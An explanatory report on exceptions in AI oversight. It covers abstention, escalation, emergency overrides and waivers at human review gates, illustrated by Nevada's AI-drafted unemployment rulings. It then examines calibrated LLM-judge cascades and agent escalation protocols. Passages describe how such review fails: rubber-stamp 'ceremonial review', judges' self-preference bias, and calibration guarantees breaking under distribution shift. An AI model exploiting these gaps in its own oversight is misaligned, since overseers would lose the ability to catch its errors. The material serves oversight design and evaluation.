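# Abstention, escalation and emergency authority in AI oversight, and how to record exceptions

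## Exceptions in AI oversight: abstaining, escalating and overriding

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. In that paper, stepping in can mean correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, or retraining or redesigning the system. Much of this work happens at an *oversight gate*, where a reviewer must approve an AI output, action or release before it goes ahead.

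Usually the assigned reviewer approves or refuses a case. An *exception* is any case that leaves review some other way. For example, the reviewer may decline to decide, or someone with special authority may act before the reviewer has looked at the case. Exceptions may be a small share of cases, but a process that handles the rest well can still fail on them.

### A gate for unemployment appeals

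The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes an everyday gate. When someone in Nevada appeals an unemployment benefits decision, a state employee acting as referee holds a hearing and then writes a ruling within 30 days. Under the new process, a Google-run AI tool reads the hearing record and the documents, checks state law and drafts the ruling. The referee must sign the draft before it counts as a ruling. The rollout was close as of 10 March 2026, the date of the Associated Press version in Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026).

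Officials say the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, while a person takes from ten minutes to several hours. The referee's review then adds ten to thirty minutes. The contract with Google sets a 90 percent success rate, based on how many rulings state workers judge to be correct, and the state wants somewhat better than that. At exactly 90 percent, a hundred of every thousand drafts would be wrong. The referee has to catch these before signing, and there may be no later chance to do so. A lawyer with Nevada Legal Services says in Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases* that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment on questions of fact for the referee's.

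In the ordinary process the department planned in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, a referee who agrees with the draft signs and issues it. If the referee disagrees, they revise the draft and the department investigates the discrepancy.

### One appeal, several ways out

In this example, the claimant, Dana, and the rules for the harder cases are invented (Nevada's own rules may differ). A warehouse fired Dana for missing shifts, she says she was ill, and the tool drafts a decision awarding her benefits. Ordinarily, the referee signs the award or rewrites it as a denial.

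Suppose the referee does neither. She has read the doctor's notes but cannot tell whether state law excuses absences for this illness, so she writes that she declines to decide and explains why. This is *abstention*, in which a reviewer, human or AI, explicitly declines to decide a case. It establishes only that she will not decide Dana's appeal.

Refusal, recusal and silence can all look like abstention, and an agency that counts them together will misread its numbers. A referee who rewrites the award as a denial has refused the draft, but she has made a decision and Dana knows the outcome. *Recusal* is abstention because of a conflict of interest. For example, a referee discovers that her brother manages the warehouse and steps aside, although she may know exactly how the law applies. Any unconflicted referee can take over from her, whereas a case she gave up out of uncertainty needs someone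 who knows more. Unlike a rise in recusals, a rise in abstentions from uncertainty might mean that the drafts are getting worse.

Silence means that nobody responds, for example because the referee is off sick and the deadline passes with the draft still in her queue. Dana's case then falls under the *default on silence*, the rule for pending cases that nobody answers in time. If drafts take effect by default, a large enough backlog will turn the tool's drafts into rulings without anyone having chosen that. If drafts stay blocked by default, Dana has to wait without money.

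*Escalation* passes a case to someone with more authority, knowledge or time, who must then decide it. A referee who emails a senior colleague for an opinion has flagged the case; she has escalated it only once a particular person owes Dana an answer. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. It describes escalation pathways as specifying triggers, named parties and response times. It also finds that the literature invokes human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. An escalation path that omits these details mostly sends cases to a higher level without making anyone there responsible for deciding them.

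Now suppose the senior referee is away until Monday and Dana's landlord will evict her on Friday. *Emergency authority* is the power to act outside the normal procedure when waiting for it would cause harm. A duty manager who holds that power pays Dana based on the unsigned draft. This is a *permissive override*, a use of emergency authority that lets something proceed when the normal procedure would hold it back.

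Or suppose the referee has signed, and an hour later a clerk notices the tool has been citing the wrong statute. (Nevada's tool sometimes cited an incorrect law in testing; the department's director says his staff have fixed this.) The duty manager stops every ruling due out that afternoon, signed or not. This is a *protective halt*, the use of emergency authority to stop something the normal procedure would have allowed. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems that act through physical machines, includes a mode of human authority in which a person can pause or stop the system at any time, and a separate mode in which the person takes direct control.

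There is a decent case for making halts easy to invoke and overrides hard, because the manager can undo a mistaken halt by releasing the rulings after some delay, while a mistaken override sends out something that may be impossible to recall. But a halt that protects the procedure can still harm people. If Dana's award was correct, the halt can make her lose the apartment, just as a slow referee could, so a halt also needs a reason and an end date.

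The word "override" is confusing here because writers on AI oversight often use it for any human correction of an AI system. Chaturvedi and colleagues define override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. By that definition, a Nevada referee overrides the tool whenever she revises a draft. Such revisions are ordinary work at the gate, whereas a permissive override bypasses the gate.

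The remaining exception is the *waiver*, advance written permission for a named system not to meet a named requirement. Say the department's director signs a memo that lets the appeals tool issue small awards without a referee's signature until June. Dana's award falls below the limit, so it goes out without anyone looking at it. The duty manager who made the one-off override knew the amount and the eviction date, but the director could not have known about Dana's appeal, because it did not exist when he signed. He was judging a type of case, and his decision can be right for the type but wrong for her. An override also ends with its case, whereas a waiver runs until its expiry date or, if it has none, until somebody thinks to withdraw it.

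### Why gates need exceptions, and exceptions need a record

India's subsidised food programme uses Aadhaar, the country's biometric identity scheme, to check who is collecting rations. The check involves no AI-written draft, but it is a gate in the sense that somebody must pass it before the benefit goes ahead. *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) reports an average failure rate of 2.5% for December 2017. Even at that rate, failures affected 94,030 ration cards in the state that month.

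*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) found that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries of India's largest social protection programme lost access to benefits at some point during reforms that imposed stricter biometric identity requirements. The figure covers the reforms as a whole and does not isolate failed matches at the counter, but it gives a sense of the harm that strict identity checks can do to people entitled to benefits.

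The government had written an exception path. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Aadhaar Related Technical Glitches* (2020), an answer to a question in parliament, states that nobody can lose benefits because authentication failed. It cites December 2017 guidelines under which, if online authentication is not feasible, staff may provide the benefit to a person who has an Aadhaar after recording the transaction in a register. The register is to be reviewed and audited periodically.

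On paper, that is most of what an exception path needs. But a member of parliament had already asked how many people had used the exception mechanisms since October 2017. The Ministry's earlier answer, *Denial of Entitlement to Beneficiaries on Aadhaar Authentication* (2018), contains no number and describes the original circular as advisory. Some states may have kept careful registers, but nobody could use that answer to compare the 94,030 failures with the number of people staff had served by hand and learn how many had gone home without food.

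An exception path can also fail because people use it too freely and without telling senior officials. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found such a case at NASA. In 1985, after a rubber seal in a booster joint had evidently failed on one flight, the manager of the booster project, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a launch constraint on later flights. He then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight in January 1986. The senior officials responsible for that launch did not know about the waivers, the constraint, or the reason for it. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the Commission found that the readiness review for the flight did not mention the matter. Each waiver may have looked defensible for its own flight, but together the six came close to repealing the constraint without the agreement of anyone above Mulloy.

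### The log, the register and the balance

An outsider could notice such a pattern only if two records existed. One is the *event log*, which automatically records what the system and its reviewers did. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* proposes a log that covers the system's proposals, the results of automatic rule checks, alerts, human interventions and final outcomes. In Dana's case, the log would contain a draft at 9:02, no signature, and a payment at 16:10 under the duty manager's account, but not the eviction.

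The *exception register* lists exceptions, each with its reason, authoriser, scope, expiry and outcome. A person has to supply the reason, and may forget or choose not to. *Reconciliation* means matching the event log to the exception register and explaining every item found in only one of them. A payment in the log with no entry in the register is an exception that nobody has reported. An entry in the register with no matching event in the log could be an override that the manager authorised but never used, or the log could be incomplete.

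There is also a simple sum to check before matching individual items:

> cases entering the gate = cases decided normally + exceptions closed + exceptions still open

If 1,000 drafts enter and referees sign or revise 960 of them, the register has to account for the other 40. For the sum to mean anything, the people counting have to hold to some conventions:

- They count a batch only after every deadline in it has passed, since before then some cases are just waiting their turn. A case that ran out of time is an exception, whatever the default did with it.
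- Each case counts once. If the referee abstains and a senior referee then decides, that is one closed exception and not an abstention plus a normal decision.
- An exception closes when its outcome is on record. Dana's emergency payment stays open until someone has reviewed it, even though the money has gone.
- A case that passes under a waiver is an exception in its own right, so one waiver may stand behind hundreds of them.
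- If a halt catches a ruling that the referee had already signed, the case moves out of the normal column.

The left-hand side should come from a source outside the gate, such as the number of hearings held. Otherwise, a case that somebody routed around the gate will be missing from both sides, and the two sides will still match.

Even when the counts balance perfectly, they don't show whether referees read the cases they signed. A referee who signs without reading has in effect abstained without telling anyone, and her case is recorded as normal. In the Engadget article, Michele Evermore, a former US Labor Department official, raised this worry about Nevada, describing a referee who only has to check a box and is under pressure to clear a backlog. Chaturvedi and colleagues call the result ceremonial review, and report repeated warnings in the literature that it sets in when reviewers are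 overloaded or the output is fluent enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists remedies, including documenting reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, auditing a sample of agreements, and assuring reviewers that overruling the system won't harm their careers. The effort of abstaining probably matters too, because a referee will tend to sign if "I don't know" means an afternoon of paperwork and a signature takes no effort.

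The sum also omits exceptions that someone decided against. On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer raised concerns about the cold, and a deputy manager suggested alerting the programme manager at the next level up. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager, did not. When a questioner for the Commission asked whether he was the one who had decided not to escalate, he said, "That is correct, sir." A register of exceptions would not have recorded this decision unless the rules had required escalation for that kind of concern.

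### Questions to put to each case

The same questions apply to an exception path in a benefits office, an AI company or a hospital.

1. *Who may invoke it?* The answer should be a person or a role. Gaube and colleagues count authority as only one part of being able to intervene, alongside expertise, a correct understanding of the situation and the willingness to act, so it is worth asking whether the person who holds the power would ever use it.
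2. *On what test?* "Where waiting would cause harm" fits nearly any case that someone wants to hurry. A usable test states which harm, how soon, and how sure the person must be.
3. *For how long?* This covers the expiry date and also what happens on that date if nobody does anything.
4. *Who checks it?* It should not be the person who invoked it, and the check has to come soon enough to matter. Nevada planned for a governance committee to meet weekly while the state tunes its tool and quarterly once the tool is live, according to Engadget. If that committee were the only check on overrides, a bad one could stand for almost three months.
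5. *What record remains?* A stranger to the case should be able to start from the event in the log and find who authorised the exception, for what reason, and how it turned out.

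## AI judges that abstain and refer hard cases

A referee with a doubtful draft can sign it and risk a wrong ruling, or pass it on and use up somebody else's time. The standard way to weigh these options comes from pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived a rule for when a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "award" and "deny") should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the model assigns one penalty to a wrong answer and another to a declined case. The classifier should decline whenever the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for declining.

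Suppose a wrong ruling costs 100 and a referral to a person costs 5, in whatever unit the office likes. If p is the chance that the tool's answer is wrong, answering has an expected cost of 100p, so the tool should refer the case when

> 100p > 5, which means p > 5%

For a yes-or-no question, the tool should award benefits if the claimant's chance of being entitled is above 95%, deny them if it is below 5%, and refer everything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the tool doesn't need to determine the exact probability, only whether it is above or below each threshold.

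So far the person who receives the case never makes a mistake. If she errs in 2% of cases, a referral costs 5 for her time plus an expected 2 for her errors:

> 100p > 5 + (2% × 100), which means p > 7%

The 2% error rate must be her rate on the cases she will receive. Those are the hard ones, so a rate measured on her ordinary caseload is probably too low. If she errs in 12% of the hard cases, the threshold rises to 17%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a referral cost that can vary by case, which allows this adjustment.

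Two research fields grew out of this problem. In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when it is confident enough, and researchers measure its error rate on the cases it answers and its *coverage*, the share of cases it answers. *Learning to defer* also estimates how well the human would do on each case. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100 and a referral as a loss of 5. If the tool has a 30% chance of error on an appeal and the referee has a 28% chance, referral prevents an expected loss of 2 but adds a loss of 5. On these numbers, the tool should decide the appeal itself, even though it is one of the hardest. If the error rates are 10% and 1%, the appeal is easier for both of them, but the tool should refer it because referral prevents an expected loss of 9. These calculations leave out any right the claimant has to a human decision.

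Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule stops giving the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. With language models, these estimation errors can be large.

### How "Trust or Escalate" works

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system that doesn't assume a model's confidence is accurate. Its judges are language models that read two answers to the same request and decide which one people would prefer. Developers use such judges because paying people to compare a million pairs of answers is impractical.

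The researchers first checked how well a judge's confidence matches its accuracy. On AlpacaEval, a set of requests to chatbots, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority on 72% of pairs. The average gap between its confidence and its agreement rate was about 22 percentage points, whether the researchers read the confidence off the model's output probabilities or asked the model to state a number.

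Their replacement is called *simulated annotators*. They prompt the judge five times about the same pair, each time with five example choices from a different human annotator. Say the five runs put the probability that people prefer answer A at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The judge then picks A with a confidence of 0.7, the average of the five. If the runs had agreed more, the confidence would have been higher.

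This cut the gap on AlpacaEval to 9.5 points. I would be a bit wary of the name, though.

When the researchers gave the example choices random labels, the gap still fell to 11.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from varying the examples, and little from imitating particular people.

The researchers next decide how much confidence is enough, using a *calibration set* of typically 500 pairs for which they already know the human preference. They start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lower it step by step. At each step they count how often the judge disagreed with people on the pairs where its confidence was above the threshold. They then compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, to allow for luck in a small sample.

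Suppose the user will accept up to 10% disagreement. At one threshold, 200 calibration pairs qualify and the judge got 12 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 6% and the upper bound at 90% confidence is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, 300 pairs qualify and the judge got 27 wrong. The observed rate of 9% is below the limit, but the upper bound is about 11.5%, so this threshold fails. The procedure then stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

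The guarantee has two parts:

> P(judge agrees with people, given that it answers) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here α is the disagreement that the user will accept, and δ is the risk of an unlucky calibration set. The researchers set δ to 10%, so at least 90% of calibration sets should yield a threshold that keeps disagreement at or below α.

Finally, the researchers arrange several judges in a *cascade*. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, evaluates each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated only on pairs that the earlier judges declined. The researchers also divide δ among the judges. With three judges, each may fail with a probability of 3.3%, which keeps the chance that any of them fails within 10%. If every judge keeps disagreement below α on the pairs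 it answers, the cascade as a whole does too.

Jung and colleagues ran the cascade on three datasets, with 1,000 random splits into calibration and test cases for each.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of online posts) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (conversations with chatbots) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (a benchmark for testing judges) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

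GPT-4-turbo met these targets in none of the runs when it had to answer everything. When the researchers set its threshold on TL;DR from the observed error rate alone, without the upper bound, coverage was slightly higher, at 57.7%, but only 47.5% of runs met the target.

On Chatbot Arena, the cheaper models in the cascade decided most of the answered pairs, leaving only 17.5% to GPT-4-turbo. Whether the cascade saves money depends on the number of simulated annotators. With five, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With one, it cost about a third less than that baseline, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

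The cascade also seems to abstain more often on pairs that people find hard to judge. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments on each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on pairs the cascade answered, compared with 82% on pairs it declined.

If GPT-4-turbo, the last judge, also declines, the pair drops out of the results. Nobody has to decide the case, so this last step is not an escalation in the sense used here, despite the paper's title. Dropping pairs is fine for comparing chatbots, but an office that copies the design has to add a person at the end to decide the remaining cases.

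### What later judges do when they are unsure

Researchers have since found ways to measure confidence with less computation. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and averages the two probabilities. A judge that prefers whichever answer comes first will favour a different answer each time, which pulls the average towards 50% and makes an abstention more likely. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences, this signal separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than simulated annotators did, with two model calls instead of five.

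With a 10% limit on errors, the actual error rate stayed between 9.7% and 9.9%, but the share of cases answered ranged from 25% for the smallest judge on MT-Bench to 98% for a larger one on an easier benchmark. With a 5% limit, the smallest judge answered only 1.8% of MT-Bench cases and the largest answered 7.2%. These were modest open models, and a stronger judge might answer more, but an office that wants few errors should first check how many cases its judge will answer.

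An unsure judge can also look for more evidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge checks whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is not confident, it runs a web search and tries again, and it abstains only if it remains unsure. With a 20% error limit, search raised one judge's coverage from 7% to 82% on questions that people had typed into Google, so many of its abstentions had evidently come from missing information. But in 14% to 29% of cases, the search results made the judge less certain.

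Other designs give a partial answer. The judge in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) produces a shortlist that probably contains the answer people would prefer, and picks a single winner only when it can certify the choice. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns a score into a range, so a judge might rate a text "between 3 and 5". Either could save time for the person who gets the case next, but could also bias her towards the machine's answer.

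### Where the guarantee stops

A guarantee of 90% agreement applies to the answered cases as a group. Suppose a judge answers 1,000 appeals, 900 in English and 100 in Spanish. If it agrees with people on 94% of the English appeals and 54% of the Spanish ones, overall agreement is exactly 90%. The judge meets the guarantee even though it disagrees with people on almost half of the Spanish appeals.

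For the same reason, an error limit can't replace Chow's rule. If a judge answers 900 easy cases with a 3% chance of error and 100 harder ones with a 20% chance, its average error rate is 4.7%, which meets a 5% limit. But with the costs from before, each harder case has an expected cost of 20 if the judge answers and 7 if it refers. Answering all 100 instead of referring them adds 1,300 units of expected cost, which can't be seen from the average error rate.

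Independent researchers have had mixed results with the method. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, ran the cascade with other judge models on four datasets, with a target of 85% agreement. About 90% of runs should have met that target. With simulated annotators, the share that did ranged from 37% to 91%, depending on the dataset and the judges. Their own method, which trains a separate model to estimate confidence, did better in all eight settings but reached 90% in only two.

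Jin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement, but this probably doesn't fully explain a success rate of 37%. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, so a badly ordered score should make it stop early and answer fewer cases, without breaking the error limit. The calibration and test cases also came from random splits of the same data. Another possible cause is an error in the implementation. An office that relies on such a guarantee should test it on its own cases.

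The mathematical guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this condition by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, although coverage at the 85% target fell to 55.4%. But both sets came from Chatbot Arena, so the requests were of the same general kind.

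A judge's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of eight judges across eight domains, describes calibration as depending on both the judge and the set of cases. After a change of task, a judge may still rank answers in the right order while its probabilities become unusable. Accepting verdicts at a threshold of 0.8 would then let through an unknown share of errors.

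*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a failure that can occur even when the requests stay the same, because the system under review starts to answer in a different style. If a judge favours long answers and an update makes the answers longer, the judge's scores rise without any gain in quality. The paper's remedy is to label some of the new outputs and check whether the old calibration still predicts those labels on average. If it doesn't, the user should recalibrate or stop making claims about the level of quality. The Nevada tool would therefore need a new check after every model update, even if the appeals hadn't changed.

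Sometimes the calibration and test data differ from the start. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that researchers build calibration sets to study a judge's mistakes, while test sets reflect realistic use, so the two can contain different shares of right and wrong answers. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which guarantees failed after such shifts unless someone verified them again. A calibrated threshold should therefore have an expiry date, as a waiver does.

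### Why human reviewers need reason codes

A model's confidence score doesn't show why the model is unsure, but human reviewers can usually explain their own uncertainty, and the reason determines what should happen next. Jung and colleagues let their annotators skip a pair they had no idea how to judge, as long as they gave a reason. An oversight gate can similarly have reviewers who abstain choose a reason from a short list of codes.

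| Code | Who gets the case next | What a rise in the count may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | A specialist or senior reviewer | New kinds of cases, or too little training |
| Lack of information | The same reviewer, once the missing item arrives | Incomplete files are reaching the gate |
| Lack of time | Any free reviewer, or the same one with a later deadline | Too few reviewers for the workload |
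| Conflict of interest | A reviewer with no stake in the case | Assignments ignore known relationships |

In Dana's appeal, a senior referee can settle a doubtful point of law. If the doctor's note is missing, the senior referee can't resolve the case either, and somebody should call the doctor. If the referee has forty other appeals due that day, the problem may be a lack of time, even though the law and the file are clear.

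A single code for "abstained" would send all of these cases, and the recusals too, to the same place. It would also hide why the number of abstentions changed. Suppose abstentions double from 20 to 40 a month. If the extra 20 are for lack of time, the office needs more referees, but if they are for lack of knowledge, hiring more referees with the same training won't help much. Separate codes also improve the cost estimate in Chow's rule, because a phone call to a doctor and an hour with a specialist have different costs.

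Conflicts also need separate treatment because confidence doesn't detect them. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) lists self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs, among the biases that AI judges introduce. A judge with this bias may be confident enough for its verdicts to pass a confidence threshold. The practical answer is to settle recusal when assigning the case, for example by never letting a model judge outputs from its own family. Human recusals can also involve private matters, so the code can record that a conflict exists while the details stay with someone who has a reason to know them.

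The four codes leave out cases where a reviewer has the knowledge, the file and the time, but reasonable people could still disagree. The declined pairs in *Trust or Escalate* were often like this. Another expert would only add another opinion, so these cases should go to whoever can set a policy for that type of case. A fifth code, for disputed standards, would keep them from being recorded as "lack of knowledge".

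A person who takes over a case from an AI judge should ideally form a view before seeing the judge's. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a human reviewer and an AI judge label each sampled conversation independently. The judge's reasoning becomes available only during escalation review. This protects the first human label from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or opinion already seen.

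### Abstentions on a panel

An abstention can also change whether a panel's decision counts. A *quorum* is the minimum number of members who must take part. Suppose a five-member panel with a quorum of three must decide whether to approve the release of an AI system. Two members recuse themselves because they helped build it. A third abstains because she doesn't understand the security tests. The other two vote yes.

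If the third member counts as taking part, the panel has a quorum and approves the release with two votes out of five. If she doesn't, the panel has no quorum and the default on silence applies. The effect of her abstention also depends on the majority rule. It is neutral if approval needs a majority of votes cast, but has the same effect as a no if approval needs a majority of the full panel, which is three votes.

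None of these rules is obviously wrong, but the panel has to choose one before the vote. Otherwise, members who know the likely result can pick the reading that suits them. The panel can also use the reason codes to decide how to handle each abstention. A recused member should be replaced by a substitute named in advance, because waiting won't remove the conflict. If a member abstains for lack of information, the panel can postpone the vote until the missing material arrives. A member who lacks the knowledge might get a briefing from an expert and then vote. If the panel just leaves all of these members out of the count, two people can end up making a decision meant for five.

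### Cases that nobody labels

Suppose an AI judge receives 1,000 cases, answers 600 and gets 540 of those right. Its measured accuracy is 90%, but this leaves out the 400 hard cases on which it abstained. If the judge had been forced to answer every case, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 54% (all 400 wrong) to 94% (all 400 right). Statisticians call this a *missing-outcome problem*. The cases without a known result differ systematically from the rest, so an average over the known results is misleading.

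Research papers can partly avoid the problem of deciding referred cases because their benchmarks already have an answer for every case. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-turbo with five simulated annotators agreed with people on 78.5% of all pairs, while a cascade that could abstain reached 85.8% on the 63.2% that it answered. Much of the difference comes from skipping hard pairs, so the two percentages alone don't show that the cascade is the better judge. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, an unsure judge flags a case for human review, but Badshah and colleagues explain in a footnote that they did not implement the review and excluded those cases. In a benefits office, a claimant would be waiting for a ruling on each of those cases.

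Abstention also distorts comparisons between people, because a referee who abstains on every difficult appeal will have a better accuracy record than a colleague who decides them. Reporting coverage next to accuracy helps, but readers still have to decide how to weigh one against the other. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) observed that there was no standard measure for a classifier that can decline to answer.

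Closing a case also doesn't label the decision as right or wrong. If Dana's draft takes effect because the referee didn't answer in time, her case has an outcome, but it shouldn't count as a success for the tool because no one has established whether the draft was right.

Missing labels can then affect later decisions. An office that recalibrates its judge only on the cases the judge answered learns nothing new about the cases below the threshold. The judge may now be good enough to handle them, or the human reviewers may be getting them wrong more often than anyone thinks. If the reviewers are making more mistakes, the 2% in Chow's rule is out of date, and the office has no data to correct it.

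One remedy is to have the judge record its best guess at the verdict before it refers each case, and to hide that guess from the next reviewer. The office then has a careful reviewer label a random sample of the referred cases. Suppose it samples 40 of the 400 and the judge's guess was right in 24. This suggests an accuracy of 60% on the abstained cases and 78% overall, give or take about six points. The estimate is rough, but much narrower than a range from 54% to 94%.

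*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a more efficient version. The AI judge rates everything, and people rate a subsample that draws more heavily on the types of evaluation where the judge's ratings are less predictable. Cases where the judge abstained are natural candidates for these extra human ratings. The analyst then has to correct for the uneven sampling so that the hard cases don't count for too much.

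None of this works unless the office can follow an abstained case to its end. The case's entry in the exception register should also name the person who took over and note whether anyone later checked the decision (the full record format comes near the end of this report). If the entry records only the abstention, the office can't tell whether the referral was worthwhile.

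## AI agents that stop and wait for a human decision

An AI agent, a program that takes actions towards a goal, may have to stop halfway through a task, whereas an AI judge can decline a case without changing anything outside its own queue. For example, a hotel's booking agent might cancel a guest's room and then find that the only free room costs more than the agent is allowed to spend. A person then has to decide, and the hotel needs rules for what the agent may do while it waits, whom it should ask, and what happens if nobody replies.

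*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) sets out such rules in detail. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. When Sato posted version 4 in June 2026, the IETF's website listed it as an individual draft, so no working group had adopted it. Version 7, from September 2026, had probably not been adopted either, because its file name still includes Sato's name and working groups normally rename the drafts they adopt.

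The draft mentions a reference implementation but illustrates the rules with scenarios, not results from use. It is also still unsettled. According to its revision notes, version 5 had only a placeholder for the timeout rules, and version 6 restored them.

### What happens while the agent waits

In Sato's design, control software separate from the agent can stop it because a policy requires a human decision, because the agent reports that it is too uncertain, or because the task has used up its budget. The software then puts the session into a *pending state* and rejects every action that would change the booking, even one the rules normally allow. The agent may still read records and make plans. Neither the agent nor the application it runs in can switch the mechanism off.

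The ban means that the agent can't change the booking while the approver decides. But waiting is only safe if the situation is safe when the agent stops. The hotel guest has no room during the wait, and would have been better off if the agent had asked before cancelling the old booking.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) focuses more on when the agent should stop. In this design, software checks the agent at seven points, starting when it forms a plan, so a person can review the whole plan before the agent has done anything. The last chance to stop an action is just before it takes effect. After that, the software has to reverse it, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed.

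Tallam calls passing a decision upward "Escalate". As in Sato's design, the agent stays suspended until the higher authority answers. That authority may be a person, another agent with more permissions, or an external workflow, so an escalated case might never reach a human. Sato's design, by contrast, accepts decisions only from named people.

Escalate also takes no deadline, although two related operations, "Pause" and "Defer", can. When a Defer deadline passes, the software often issues a Pause or an Escalate, so a wait with a time limit can become an open-ended one. Tallam's test implementation evaluates policies in a few microseconds, but a person may take hours to reply. An organisation that uses this design has to add its own time limit.

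Sato specifies that the organisation draws up an ordered list of approvers and gives each at least 60 seconds to answer. If the first approver doesn't answer in time, the software notifies the next one within 30 seconds. If it can't deliver the message, it moves on to the next approver immediately.

By default, the software reminds an approver after five minutes without activity, and after three unanswered reminders it treats the approver's time as used up. Someone who officially has an hour could lose the chance to decide after fifteen or twenty minutes in a meeting.

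### What the approver can answer

The draft defines six types of human decision, although the count was given as five in version 4 and corrected in version 6. Some of these decisions call for a *Decision Rationale Record*, a separate entry that explains the approver's reasoning.

| Decision | What happens next | Rationale record |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The agent takes the requested action, if policy permits it | Optional, except in medicine, aviation and nuclear work |
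| Approve with constraints | The agent takes the action within stated limits | Recommended, and required in the same three fields |
| Redirect | The agent takes a different action that the approver names | Optional |
| Terminate | The session ends and the agent loses its permissions | Required |
| Defer | The approver gets more time, once per case | Optional |
| Approve with payment | The agent gets a larger budget and continues | Optional |

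After the approver says yes, the software checks the action against policy again and blocks it if policy forbids it, so an approval can't override policy. If someone cancels the larger project during the wait, the software ends the session and tells the approver that an answer is no longer needed.

The rationale record contains a category, such as "safety assessment" or "insufficient context", and an explanation in the approver's own words. For a decision to terminate, the approver must also state the safety basis. The approver can add a reference, such as an incident number. Nobody can edit the record afterwards. The event log stores the record's identifier, so an auditor can look up the reason for a decision. The software checks that the approver has filled in the required fields but doesn't evaluate their content, so a one-word explanation would pass.

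The reviewer's digital signature covers the case number, her identity, the decision and the time, but not the action, so the record alone doesn't prove what she approved. To find out whether she approved a particular payment, an auditor must also check the software's signature on the original request. If anyone submits another answer after the case has closed, the software rejects it and logs the attempt.

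The list of decisions has no plain refusal. Sato defines a "deny" answer only for prompts in which the agent asks for clarification or confirmation before it acts, and the draft leaves open whether "deny" should be its own decision type. For other escalations, an approver who wants to block one action must either come up with a different action or end the whole session and write a safety justification. Approving usually takes only a signature, so it would be better to allow a simple refusal in every case.

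Approvers also cannot abstain. An approver who doesn't understand a case can defer it, but this only postpones her decision, by at most her original time limit. To pass the case on, she has to let the time limit expire, and the log then shows a timeout, whatever her reason was. An "abstain" answer with a reason code would let her pass the case on without waiting and record why.

### When nobody answers

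Sato requires the organisation to decide in advance what an agent should do if the human doesn't answer. In one of the draft's scenarios, an agent has to ask a patient's oncologist before starting her next cycle of chemotherapy. The oncologist answers in the draft, but if he didn't, the agent would follow the default the organisation had already chosen.

| Default on silence | What happens to the treatment | Harm it risks |
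|---|---|---|
| Deny | The clinic gets a definite no | The patient misses treatment she needs |
| Wait | The treatment stays on hold | The same delay, perhaps without anyone noticing |
| Pass on | Another doctor gets the request | Someone who doesn't know the patient decides, or the next doctor doesn't answer either |
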